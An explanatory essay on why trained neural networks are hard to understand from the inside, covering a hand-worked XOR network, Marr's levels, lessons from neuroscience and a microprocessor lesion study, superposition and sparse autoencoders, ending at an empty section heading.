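# Methodological obstacles to understanding trained neural networks from the inside

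## What does it mean to understand a trained network from the inside?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of such a model can print every number, record every intermediate result while the program runs, and change any of them before running it again. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Despite this access, nobody can explain how a large model does most of what it does.

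For someone who has the files, the main difficulty in understanding a trained network is its complexity, not secrecy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the training process in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, where they write that the central challenge "is not opacity, but complexity".

### The parts of a network

The basic part of a network is a unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The output is the unit's activation. The weights stay the same for every input to the network, while the activations change with the input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous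 layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

A network's weights start out random. A training program then runs examples through the network, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size. Engineers choose the architecture, the data, the task and this learning rule, but they don't choose the resulting weights, which is why somebody has to investigate them afterwards.

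Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something back to it, and after the last layer the model turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token. The reading and adding is done by attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head moves information from one token's stream into another's. An MLP layer is a small network of the kind just described, with one hidden layer, and it works on one token at a time. Its hidden units are the transformer's "neurons". McCormick (2025) points out that a head can alter only some aspects of the vector, whereas an MLP layer's addition can presumably reach nearly all of them. Because all the parts add to the same running sum, a part near the end of the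 model receives a mixture of everything that earlier parts added, and much of the work of understanding the model is tracing which part added what.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

A small network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output h1 − 2·h2. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, contains nearly the same network. When both inputs are 1, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. The table shows all four cases, followed by the outputs after a researcher removes one unit by setting its activation to zero.

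| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Output without h2 | Output without h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The intact network outputs 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. This function is called XOR, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of the simplest kind can compute it. The textbook version also applies ReLU to the output. This doesn't change what the intact network outputs, but once h1 is removed, it turns the −2 in the corner into 0, so the removal seems to do less harm.

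Suppose a researcher could see only the damage caused by removing each unit. Removing h2 spoils only the case where both inputs are 1, while removing h1 spoils every case where at least one input is 1. Both findings are correct, but neither describes the algorithm. For example, h2 could detect that both inputs are 1, or it could measure how far their sum exceeds 1. Under either account, removing h2 would cause the same damage in all four cases.

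The damage also depends on the value the researcher substitutes for the unit's activation. The average activation of h1 over the four inputs is 1, and fixing h1 at that average gives outputs of 1, 1, 1 and −1. The two middle outputs, which were wrong when h1 was set to zero, are now correct, but the first, which was correct, is now wrong.

The network adds its inputs, then subtracts twice the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Anyone can see this from the formulas, because the network has only nine weights and biases, and all but two of them are 1 or 0. Reading the formulas this way does not work for a network with billions of weights.

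### Understanding as a short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described the same gap in networks that perform practical tasks. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects, and students come to understand that code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and its makers can inspect all of them and still be unable to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

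For these two researchers, understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody has found a comparably short set for Go. They doubted that one exists for object recognition, since much of what a capable network stores is facts about a complicated world that can't be derived from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. They concluded that studying how a network learns is more useful than studying the trained network. Some of their evidence is now dated. They wrote that nobody familiar with the methods of 2019 would say those methods provided a good understanding of a model like GPT-2, but researchers have since traced some individual computations in language models, such as how attention heads identify the indirect object of a sentence.

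*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) makes a more hopeful comparison, between understanding a network and working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Operating systems are enormous too, yet engineers often manage to reverse engineer them eventually. In this analogy, the weights are the program and the activations are its memory. A weight can't be understood without knowing what the activations it connects represent. For example, the −2 in the small network makes sense only to someone who knows what h1 and h2 measure.

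The balloon argument seems to count more against listing a network's knowledge than against explaining its machinery, because a short account of how a model looks up a fact need not contain the facts. Experiments have to settle whether real networks keep knowledge and machinery separate. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for their conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They also accept that understanding is linked to compression, but note that a shorter version isn't always easier to understand, as with a zip file.

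### Marr's three levels

People who disagree about whether anyone understands a network are often asking different questions about it. The neuroscientist David Marr sorted such questions into levels. An early scheme, by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four; the version in Marr's 1982 book, which Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply to language models, has three:

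- The computational level concerns the problem that a system solves and what an ideal solution would be.
- The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps by which the system arrives at its answer.
- The implementation level concerns the physical realisation of those steps.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier rings up the items, and addition has that property, so addition is the problem the machine solves. Knowing this doesn't tell us how the machine carries digits, or whether it uses gears or a chip. For the small network, the problem is "exactly one of the two", the algorithm is the rule about the sum, and the implementation is whatever hardware does the arithmetic.

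Work at the computational level can be informative without examining a model's internals. Ku and colleagues describe a study that began with the fact that language models are trained to predict the next token. The researchers inferred that models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29. This reasoning predicts the model's behaviour but does not reveal the procedure it uses to count.

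Researchers disagree about which level an artificial neuron belongs to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put matrix multiplication and hardware at the implementation level, where they think formal knowledge is essentially complete, and place the missing understanding at higher levels. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, by analogy with the brain. The same finding can therefore count as "implementation" in one paper and "algorithm" in another. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that one can also fill in the levels without learning anything, by calling the network's vectors its representations and a run of the network its algorithm.

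The level of explanation that matters depends on who is asking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses the example of a bank's system for scoring loan risk. A teller needs to know what to type in and what comes out. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, and a regulator wants to know whether a foreign birthplace was one of those facts. These are computational questions, and answering them may require studying the world the data came from more than the network. The engineers who have to fix the system need to know how it gets from input to output, which is also what most researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know. Individual weights are rarely a useful answer to that question.

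### Reading, altering and explaining

Reading a network means recording its activations and working out what information they carry. In the small network, a value of 1 in h2 or 2 in h1 shows that both inputs are on, but reading alone does not show how either value affects the output. Altering a network means changing a part and observing the result, as in the removals above. Explaining a network also requires working out which operation each part performs and how the operations fit together.

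Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat each step from one activity to the next as a separate inference. Information may be present in a network but unused. A part may matter for a behaviour while its function stays unclear, because "the same intervention effect may be consistent with different accounts". They propose stating the supposed operation first, then deriving predictions that could distinguish it from its rivals. This works on h2, which can be tested by setting x1 to 2 and x2 to 0, so that only one input is on. If h2 detects "both on", it should stay at 0; if it measures how far the sum exceeds 1, it should be 1. The result is 1, which fits the second account.

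*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two phases, first finding the smallest set of parts responsible for a behaviour, then stating the algorithm those parts carry out. For the two-unit network, the first phase teaches the researcher nothing new, because both units are necessary and it returns the whole network.

### What counts as an explanation

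Mechanistic explanation has no agreed formal definition. Simon and colleagues report that many researchers instead rely on working assumptions: activations encode variables, often called features; layers combine these features in structured circuits; and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can at least partly follow. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has many results but little consensus on a framework for organizing them.

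Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. They take this account from philosophers of science, who have long debated mechanisms in biology. The organisation matters as much as the parts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, ask for something more specific to computing, namely a translation of the network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand.

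Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation. It must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could fail. They also distinguish two senses in which researchers use "faithfulness". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's.

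The second standard is harder to meet because an explanation can predict every output of the small network correctly and still misdescribe how the network computes them. For example, one natural explanation is that the network computes "at least one" and "both", then subtracts the second from the first. This gives the correct outputs, 0, 1, 1, 0, but it implies that h1 is 1 when both inputs are on, and h1 is actually 2.

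When several explanations survive, researchers need criteria for choosing between them. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), collects criteria from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, success on data that the explanation's proposers had not seen, and being hard to vary. The paper scores an explanation E as log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity, and calls E hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. A four-row lookup table and the rule about the sum both fit the four cases perfectly, but only the rule predicts an output for an input of 2. The score's weak point is k, because different measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently. *Evaluating Explanations* lists a clear definition of simplicity among the things the field still needs.

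A deeper disagreement is whether there is one right explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, and their notion of explanatory faithfulness depends on it. Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". A biologist can describe a neuron's firing as a single event or as the opening and closing of ion channels, depending on what they want to explain or control, and neither is the one real description. Judging by the small network, the two positions are closer than they sound. The descriptions of its rule and of its individual multiplications are both true, but "at least one, minus both" is false of h1 whatever the purpose. Checking an explanation this way is much harder in large models, because a feature may be spread over many neurons and the researcher must first decide which units to compare. Even on a small algorithmic task, two teams have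 published explanations of the same model that cannot both be correct.

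## What can be done to a network that cannot be done to a brain?

Both of those teams had complete access to the model they disagreed about, which no neuroscientist has even for the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The experiments themselves are similar, though, and network researchers borrowed or reinvented many of them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, match up the two fields' methods at length. The main pairs are these:

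| Purpose | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity | Electrodes and scanners pick up some of the neurons, or averages over many, with noise | Software logs every activation |
| Remove a part | Lesions destroy tissue; magnetic pulses or light can silence it for a while | Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average |
| Force a part into a state | Optogenetics: researchers genetically modify neurons so that light switches them on or off | Activation editing sets a unit to any value |
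| Transplant a state | Almost no counterpart | Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another |
| Map the wiring | A connectome shows which neurons connect | The weights give every connection, with its sign and strength |

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* for decades, and He and colleagues cite it as a case where the map alone did not explain the animal's behaviour. This is partly because a connectome usually leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, while a network's weights include both. But Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that a circuit rarely corresponds one-to-one with a step in an algorithm, a problem that a better map wouldn't solve. They give this as one reason why large brain-mapping projects have,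 in another neuroscientist's words, "overpromised and underdelivered".

### Olah's list of advantages

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Chris Olah, 2021) lists six advantages of studying networks rather than brains. Three are in the table: researchers can record all the neurons, read all the weights and intervene exactly. Olah said that he knew little about neuroscience, and many of his examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers can run millions of images through a network and, if they forgot to measure something, return to the same, unchanged neurons. By ablating neurons, they have removed trees and windows from the pictures that one network generates, and have stopped a game-playing network from detecting one kind of enemy without harming its other skills.

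Another advantage is repetition. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, each detector exists in many copies with identical weights, one for each position in the image, so anyone who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimated that the human primary visual cortex, or V1, has about 150 million neurons, and that the early layers of InceptionV1, under a generous definition, have about 1,000, few enough for people to study every one. The comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because it counts the brain's neurons individually and the network's by type. Olah wrote that repetition often cuts the number of distinct neurons by a factor of 10,000 or more. At a factor of 10,000, counting every copy would give the early layers about 10 million neurons, much closer to V1. Still, the brain's edge detectors are not exact copies of one another, so a neuroscientist can't safely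 study one and skip the rest.

Researchers can also construct the ideal stimulus for an artificial neuron. A program starts with random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. This technique, called feature visualisation, can help show what a neuron detects. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs, for example, might detect the whole head, only an ear, or the way fur parts. Olah argued that if the optimised image contains a complete head with the eyes and ears in place, the neuron detects whole heads, since anything in the image is there only because it raised the activation. He added a caveat about the constraints that researchers place on the optimisation. Later results have been less favourable, and Hu and colleagues list feature visualisation among the methods whose compelling pictures may have little to do with the model's computation.

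The remaining advantage is that researchers can study identical copies of a network, as everyone who works on InceptionV1 does. Two laboratories that study mice have different mice, and each loses access to the neurons it was recording when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 of layer 4c as a car detector, and he could recognise by eye which neurons a colleague elsewhere had used to make an image. Studying a network also doesn't require harming an animal.

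Some of these advantages are weaker in large language models. Recording is still exact, but storing the results becomes a burden. Repetition helps less because a transformer has many distinct neurons, even though it applies the same MLP weights to every token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers with 49,152 MLP neurons each, or about 4.7 million in total. Optimising the input is harder because text comes in discrete tokens, so a program cannot change a word slightly as it can a pixel's brightness. The weights are all available, but the effective wiring changes with each input because attention heads compute how much information passes between tokens. Only models with published weights can serve as a shared specimen. Outsiders can reach many others only through an API, which accepts inputs and returns outputs.

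Interventions on a language model are as exact as on any other network, but there are far too many to try them all. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, cites theoretical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed for a comprehensive account of a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The number grows so fast because parts can matter in combination. Two units have four on-off combinations, and 3,510 units have 2^3510, which has more than a thousand digits.

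### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

The MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, has 3,510 switching transistors, and engineers understand it completely. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) treated the chip as an unknown organism and asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how it works. An earlier team had photographed the silicon of several chips through a microscope and reconstructed the wiring accurately enough for a simulator to run the original games for the Atari VCS, a home console that used a nearly identical chip.

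Jonas and Kording treated a simulated processor as the animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick. They had the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, at a time when most neural datasets covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. Computer science undergraduates learn how this cycle depends on adders and registers, how those are built from logic gates, and how the gates are built from transistors.

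In the lesion experiment, the researchers forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors tested.) In a brain study, those 186 might well have been reported as the main finding, and some of them labelled "Donkey Kong transistors".

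Each transistor on the chip belongs to some simple component, such as an adder, that any program can use, so none is specialised for Donkey Kong. The games execute different instructions before the first frame, so a fault may stop one game without affecting the other two. The list would probably change with a fourth game or a test that ran past the first frame. It might also change if the transistors were forced off instead of on, just as setting h1 to its average in the small XOR network caused errors on different cases than setting it to zero did. The 1,565 harmless lesions are no easier to interpret, since a transistor that matters only later in the game would look useless in this test.

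Neuroscientists have a stricter standard than the single lesion, called a double dissociation. Damage to region A must impair task X but not task Y, while damage to region B must impair Y but not X. He and colleagues describe this as stronger evidence that two functions are separate. Yet two transistors would meet the standard if damaging one stopped only Donkey Kong and damaging the other stopped only Space Invaders. The standard therefore seems to offer little protection against misreading lesions when each task mixes as many operations as a video game does.

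Most of the other analyses produced results that looked like neuroscience but explained little. Some transistors switched at rates that depended on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as cells in the visual cortex prefer certain stimuli, but none of the five examples in the paper is directly involved in setting brightness. When the researchers averaged activity over patches of the chip, they found rhythms that differed from region to region, like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Pairs of transistors were nearly uncorrelated while larger groups were strongly coordinated, as in real neurons. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, but an algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", some of which did correspond to jobs such as storing a state.

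Two methods came closer. Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, and correctly found that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, where results collect. For the game Pitfall, however, they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who had found them would still not know that the chip executes instructions. Jonas and Kording could identify the components only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

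### How far the analogy holds

Neuroscientists disagreed about what this meant for brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field believed but hadn't said aloud. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", because brains and processors differ in so many ways. Jonas and Kording had conceded many of these differences, including that a small team designed the chip, that it is deterministic, and that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But they argued that several of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain, and they saw little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful when applied to a brain.

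"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes lesioning a simulated processor while it ran Donkey Kong. No lesion could have located what is specific to Donkey Kong, because that is in the game's program and only the processor was damaged. What a trained network has learned is in its weights, so ablation at least acts on the part that contains it. The distinction is less clear for a language model following instructions in its prompt, which is a little like a processor running a program.

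Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, argued in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) that trained networks are a better place to test neuroscience's tools because they share basic properties with brains, such as many simple units working in parallel. She also saw an advantage in nobody knowing in advance how they work, because researchers who know the answer can steer a method towards it without noticing. She would judge an analysis by whether it suggests a new experiment and whether that experiment comes out as predicted, rather than by comparing the result with a known design. She would give a low rating to an analysis that yields only an intuition. She and David Bau made the case again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

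For decades, neuroscientists took a cell's strong preference for one stimulus as a sign that the cell matters for processing it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which such selectivity was a poor guide to importance and was sometimes associated with worse performance. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes a similar finding from her group. An image network contained units that fired only for particular objects, but when the team traced the flow of information, they found that those units played no part in identifying anything.

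### From single cells to populations to dynamics

Neuroscience came to depend on selective cells partly because early experimenters could record only one neuron at a time. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel shared a Nobel Prize for work that included discovering cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Others found cells that respond to faces, or to a rat's location. Hu and colleagues recount that, from the late 1960s, some researchers proposed that the brain represents objects with such cells. The half-joking extreme of this view was a single "grandmother neuron" that fires when you see or think of your grandmother.

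In the 1980s researchers began to show how much information many cells carry jointly. Neurons in the motor cortex, for instance, are each active for a broad range of arm movements, but together they indicate the direction quite precisely. In a later experiment on the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what task an animal was doing after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. More recent accounts include time by treating the activity of a whole population as a point that moves through a space, and they explain a computation by the path the point takes. Holding the eyes still is a relatively simple case. Neuroscientists think it depends on a network whose activity can come to rest anywhere along a line, with each point corresponding to an eye position.

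Research on artificial networks followed a similar path in much less time. In the 2010s researchers catalogued units that responded to recognisable objects, then learned that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. They went on to study directions in activation space, circuits, the geometry of whole layers and, for networks with feedback, trajectories. Individual units were still worth studying, and Hu and colleagues also cite work in which changing individual interpretable units altered a network's behaviour.

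Many artificial neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call this polysemanticity and regard it as an obstacle. Neuroscientists call the same phenomenon mixed selectivity, and their theoretical work presents it as useful because a population of mixed cells lets downstream neurons pick out many different combinations of facts. The two fields also tend to analyze activity differently. Neuroscientists typically compress a recording into fewer factors than there are neurons, whereas interpretability researchers often look for more features than there are neurons, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features.

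### What neuroscience has that network research lacks

Neuroscientists have had more than a century of practice at designing tasks that isolate one ability, and work on hearing shows how this can help. By the 1930s, behavioural experiments had established that people locate a sound partly by the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism for this, in which slow-conducting nerves feed an array of cells and the position of the active cell indicates the delay. His proposal gave anatomists and physiologists something specific to look for. He et al. ask whether anyone has described "deception" or "planning" in language models well enough to start looking for a mechanism.

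Designed tasks have already proved useful for studying vision models. Researchers made images with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and found that standard networks relied more on texture than on shape. Without that experiment, a researcher might spend months looking for a shape-recognition mechanism that the network hardly uses. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that their microprocessor study lacked such tasks and that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

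Neuroscientists start with a map of the brain, although specialists still argue over where one area ends and the next begins. Someone who studies face recognition knows to look first at the fusiform face area, and can draw on what others have learned about cell types and pathways. An MLP layer has no comparable map, because the order of its hidden units is arbitrary. If an engineer shuffles them together with their connections, the network computes exactly the same thing. Specialised groups of units can still form during training. Katharina Dobs, a psychologist in Giessen, and her colleagues trained one network both to recognise 450 kinds of object and to name 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units then harmed one ability and spared the other, although nobody had designed the network to separate the two tasks. Some researchers suggest that the brain may form more distinct modules than artificial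 networks do, if its learning acts more locally.

Researchers who work across neuroscience and neural network interpretability disagree about where to begin. Zhonghao He and colleagues favour starting with behaviour, then proposing an algorithm, and only then searching for the parts that carry it out. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has argued for starting with the parts when studying brains, because everyday words such as "memory" may not match anything the hardware does. Vilas and colleagues think that neuroscience overstated the promise of both approaches and has learned to combine them, using what a circuit can physically do to limit the candidate algorithms and good candidates to narrow the search for circuits.

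Vilas and colleagues' main complaint about interpretability is that many studies stop at locating a part that affects the output. Researchers who studied how language models recall facts, such as the capital of France, traced the information to MLP layers in the middle of the model. Later experiments showed that knowing where a fact is stored does not guarantee that editing those layers will successfully change it. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to first write out the whole procedure the model might be using. A model might raise the scores of everything associated with France, do the same for everything associated with capitals, combine the two and output the winner. Researchers would then identify the part that performs each step and put each step to a "severe test", one that would probably expose the hypothesis if it were false. At a minimum, the hypothesis should make different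 predictions for the trained network than for an untrained one.

*Trading places* is more pessimistic about using neuroscience's tools at all. It notes that neuroscientists have known for nearly a decade that their methods fail on simple circuits, but keep using them, largely because they lack better ones. Vilas and colleagues are more hopeful, but they criticise interpretability researchers for choosing out of habit whether to study neurons, circuits or larger modules, and they cite doubts that anyone could compute a neuron-by-neuron explanation of a large model.

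## Which units should an explanation be built from?

Researchers started with neurons partly because networks already came divided into them. An activation function such as ReLU also acts on each neuron of an MLP layer separately, which gives some reason to expect training to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because rotating all of its coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

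In practice, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A well-known example in InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher can infer little about the input from seeing that this neuron is active, or about what a later layer is doing from seeing that the layer uses it.

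Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Under this hypothesis, as Anthropic (2022) describes it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input.

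### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. Their directions lie 120 degrees apart: a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network adds the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −0.5. When only A is present, the readings are therefore 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero.

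| Features present | Stored vector | Readings on A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme fails when features coincide. When A and B are both present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out completely. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, which is a small drawback compared with the benefit of storing a third feature. The interference affects half of all inputs if each feature appears half the time.

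Someone who used the two stored numbers as the units of explanation would find both polysemantic. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they can store far more features with much less interference between any two.

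The stored pair in this example is a plain sum, like the residual stream, and the ReLU acts only when the pair is read. But MLP neuron values have already passed through an activation function. If a ReLU had also acted on the stored pair, C's vector would have become (0, 0) and the network would have lost C. So the example shows how superposition could work in the residual stream, but it is less clear that it could work the same way in MLP neurons.

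A neuron can also be polysemantic without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 when that feature is present and ⅓ otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the correct token always gets a probability of ½, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The group had tried to make language models readable by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but gave up on that approach because of this reasoning and their results.

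### Sparse autoencoders

They turned instead to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which leave the model as it is and try to recover the features afterwards. An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each entry in a long list of learned directions, called a dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

It then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, W_e is a matrix of learned weights, and b_d and b_e are biases. Training adjusts all of these to lower the loss

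‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term measures how much the rebuilt vector differs from the original. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total feature strength and so pushes most strengths to zero. The directions are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable and that several features were functional units that did not correspond to any single neuron.

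The researcher has to choose the dictionary's size and the penalty λ, and both choices affect what the SAE finds. For a lone feature of true strength s, the strength f that minimises (s − f)² + λf is s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE records a strength of 1 as 0.9 and drops anything below 0.1. A higher penalty gives fewer active features per input and a worse reconstruction. Later designs limit the active features in other ways, but the researcher still has to choose the limit. A larger dictionary makes finer distinctions, so it might have separate entries for taxis and vans where a small one has a single entry for cars. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does for a language model, but found nothing satisfactory.

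### Why the dictionary is not unique

In the three-feature network, an SAE can reach a lower loss with the wrong features. When A and B occur together, the stored vector is a + b = (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. A dictionary containing only the three true directions needs two features at strength 1 to rebuild this vector exactly, so its penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with three extra entries, one for each pair, needs only one feature, so its penalty is λ. An encoder that computes ReLU(2d·x − 1) for each of the six directions d identifies each feature on its own and each pair exactly. The larger dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though the network stored only three features. A person inspecting it would find a feature that fires cleanly when A and B are both present, and would have no reason to suspect it.

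Researchers see related effects in larger SAEs. One feature in a small dictionary splits into several in a larger one. Features can also absorb one another. For example, if a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake", the "snake" feature can also carry the first-letter information. The SAE can then reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving the S feature inactive on "snake", an exception that the feature's label doesn't mention. Training also starts from random values, so when many dictionaries score almost equally well, two runs that differ only in the random seed can learn different features.

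Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond a single model. They remained agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. Readability alone isn't enough to settle this question, because sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also produce readable features.

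Even with a perfect dictionary of features, some connections between them could be misleading. Reading feature B from the two-number network always picks up −0.5 of feature A, whether or not that link serves any purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such links interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A large weight between two features can suggest a functional role even if the two are never active together. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the calculated links between features went unused across millions of tokens.

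Replacing neurons with other units does not have to mean using more units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studied AlexNet, an early image classifier, using principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. A few components accounted for much of the variation, and participants in a user study found the most important components easier to interpret than the most important neurons.

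### Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits

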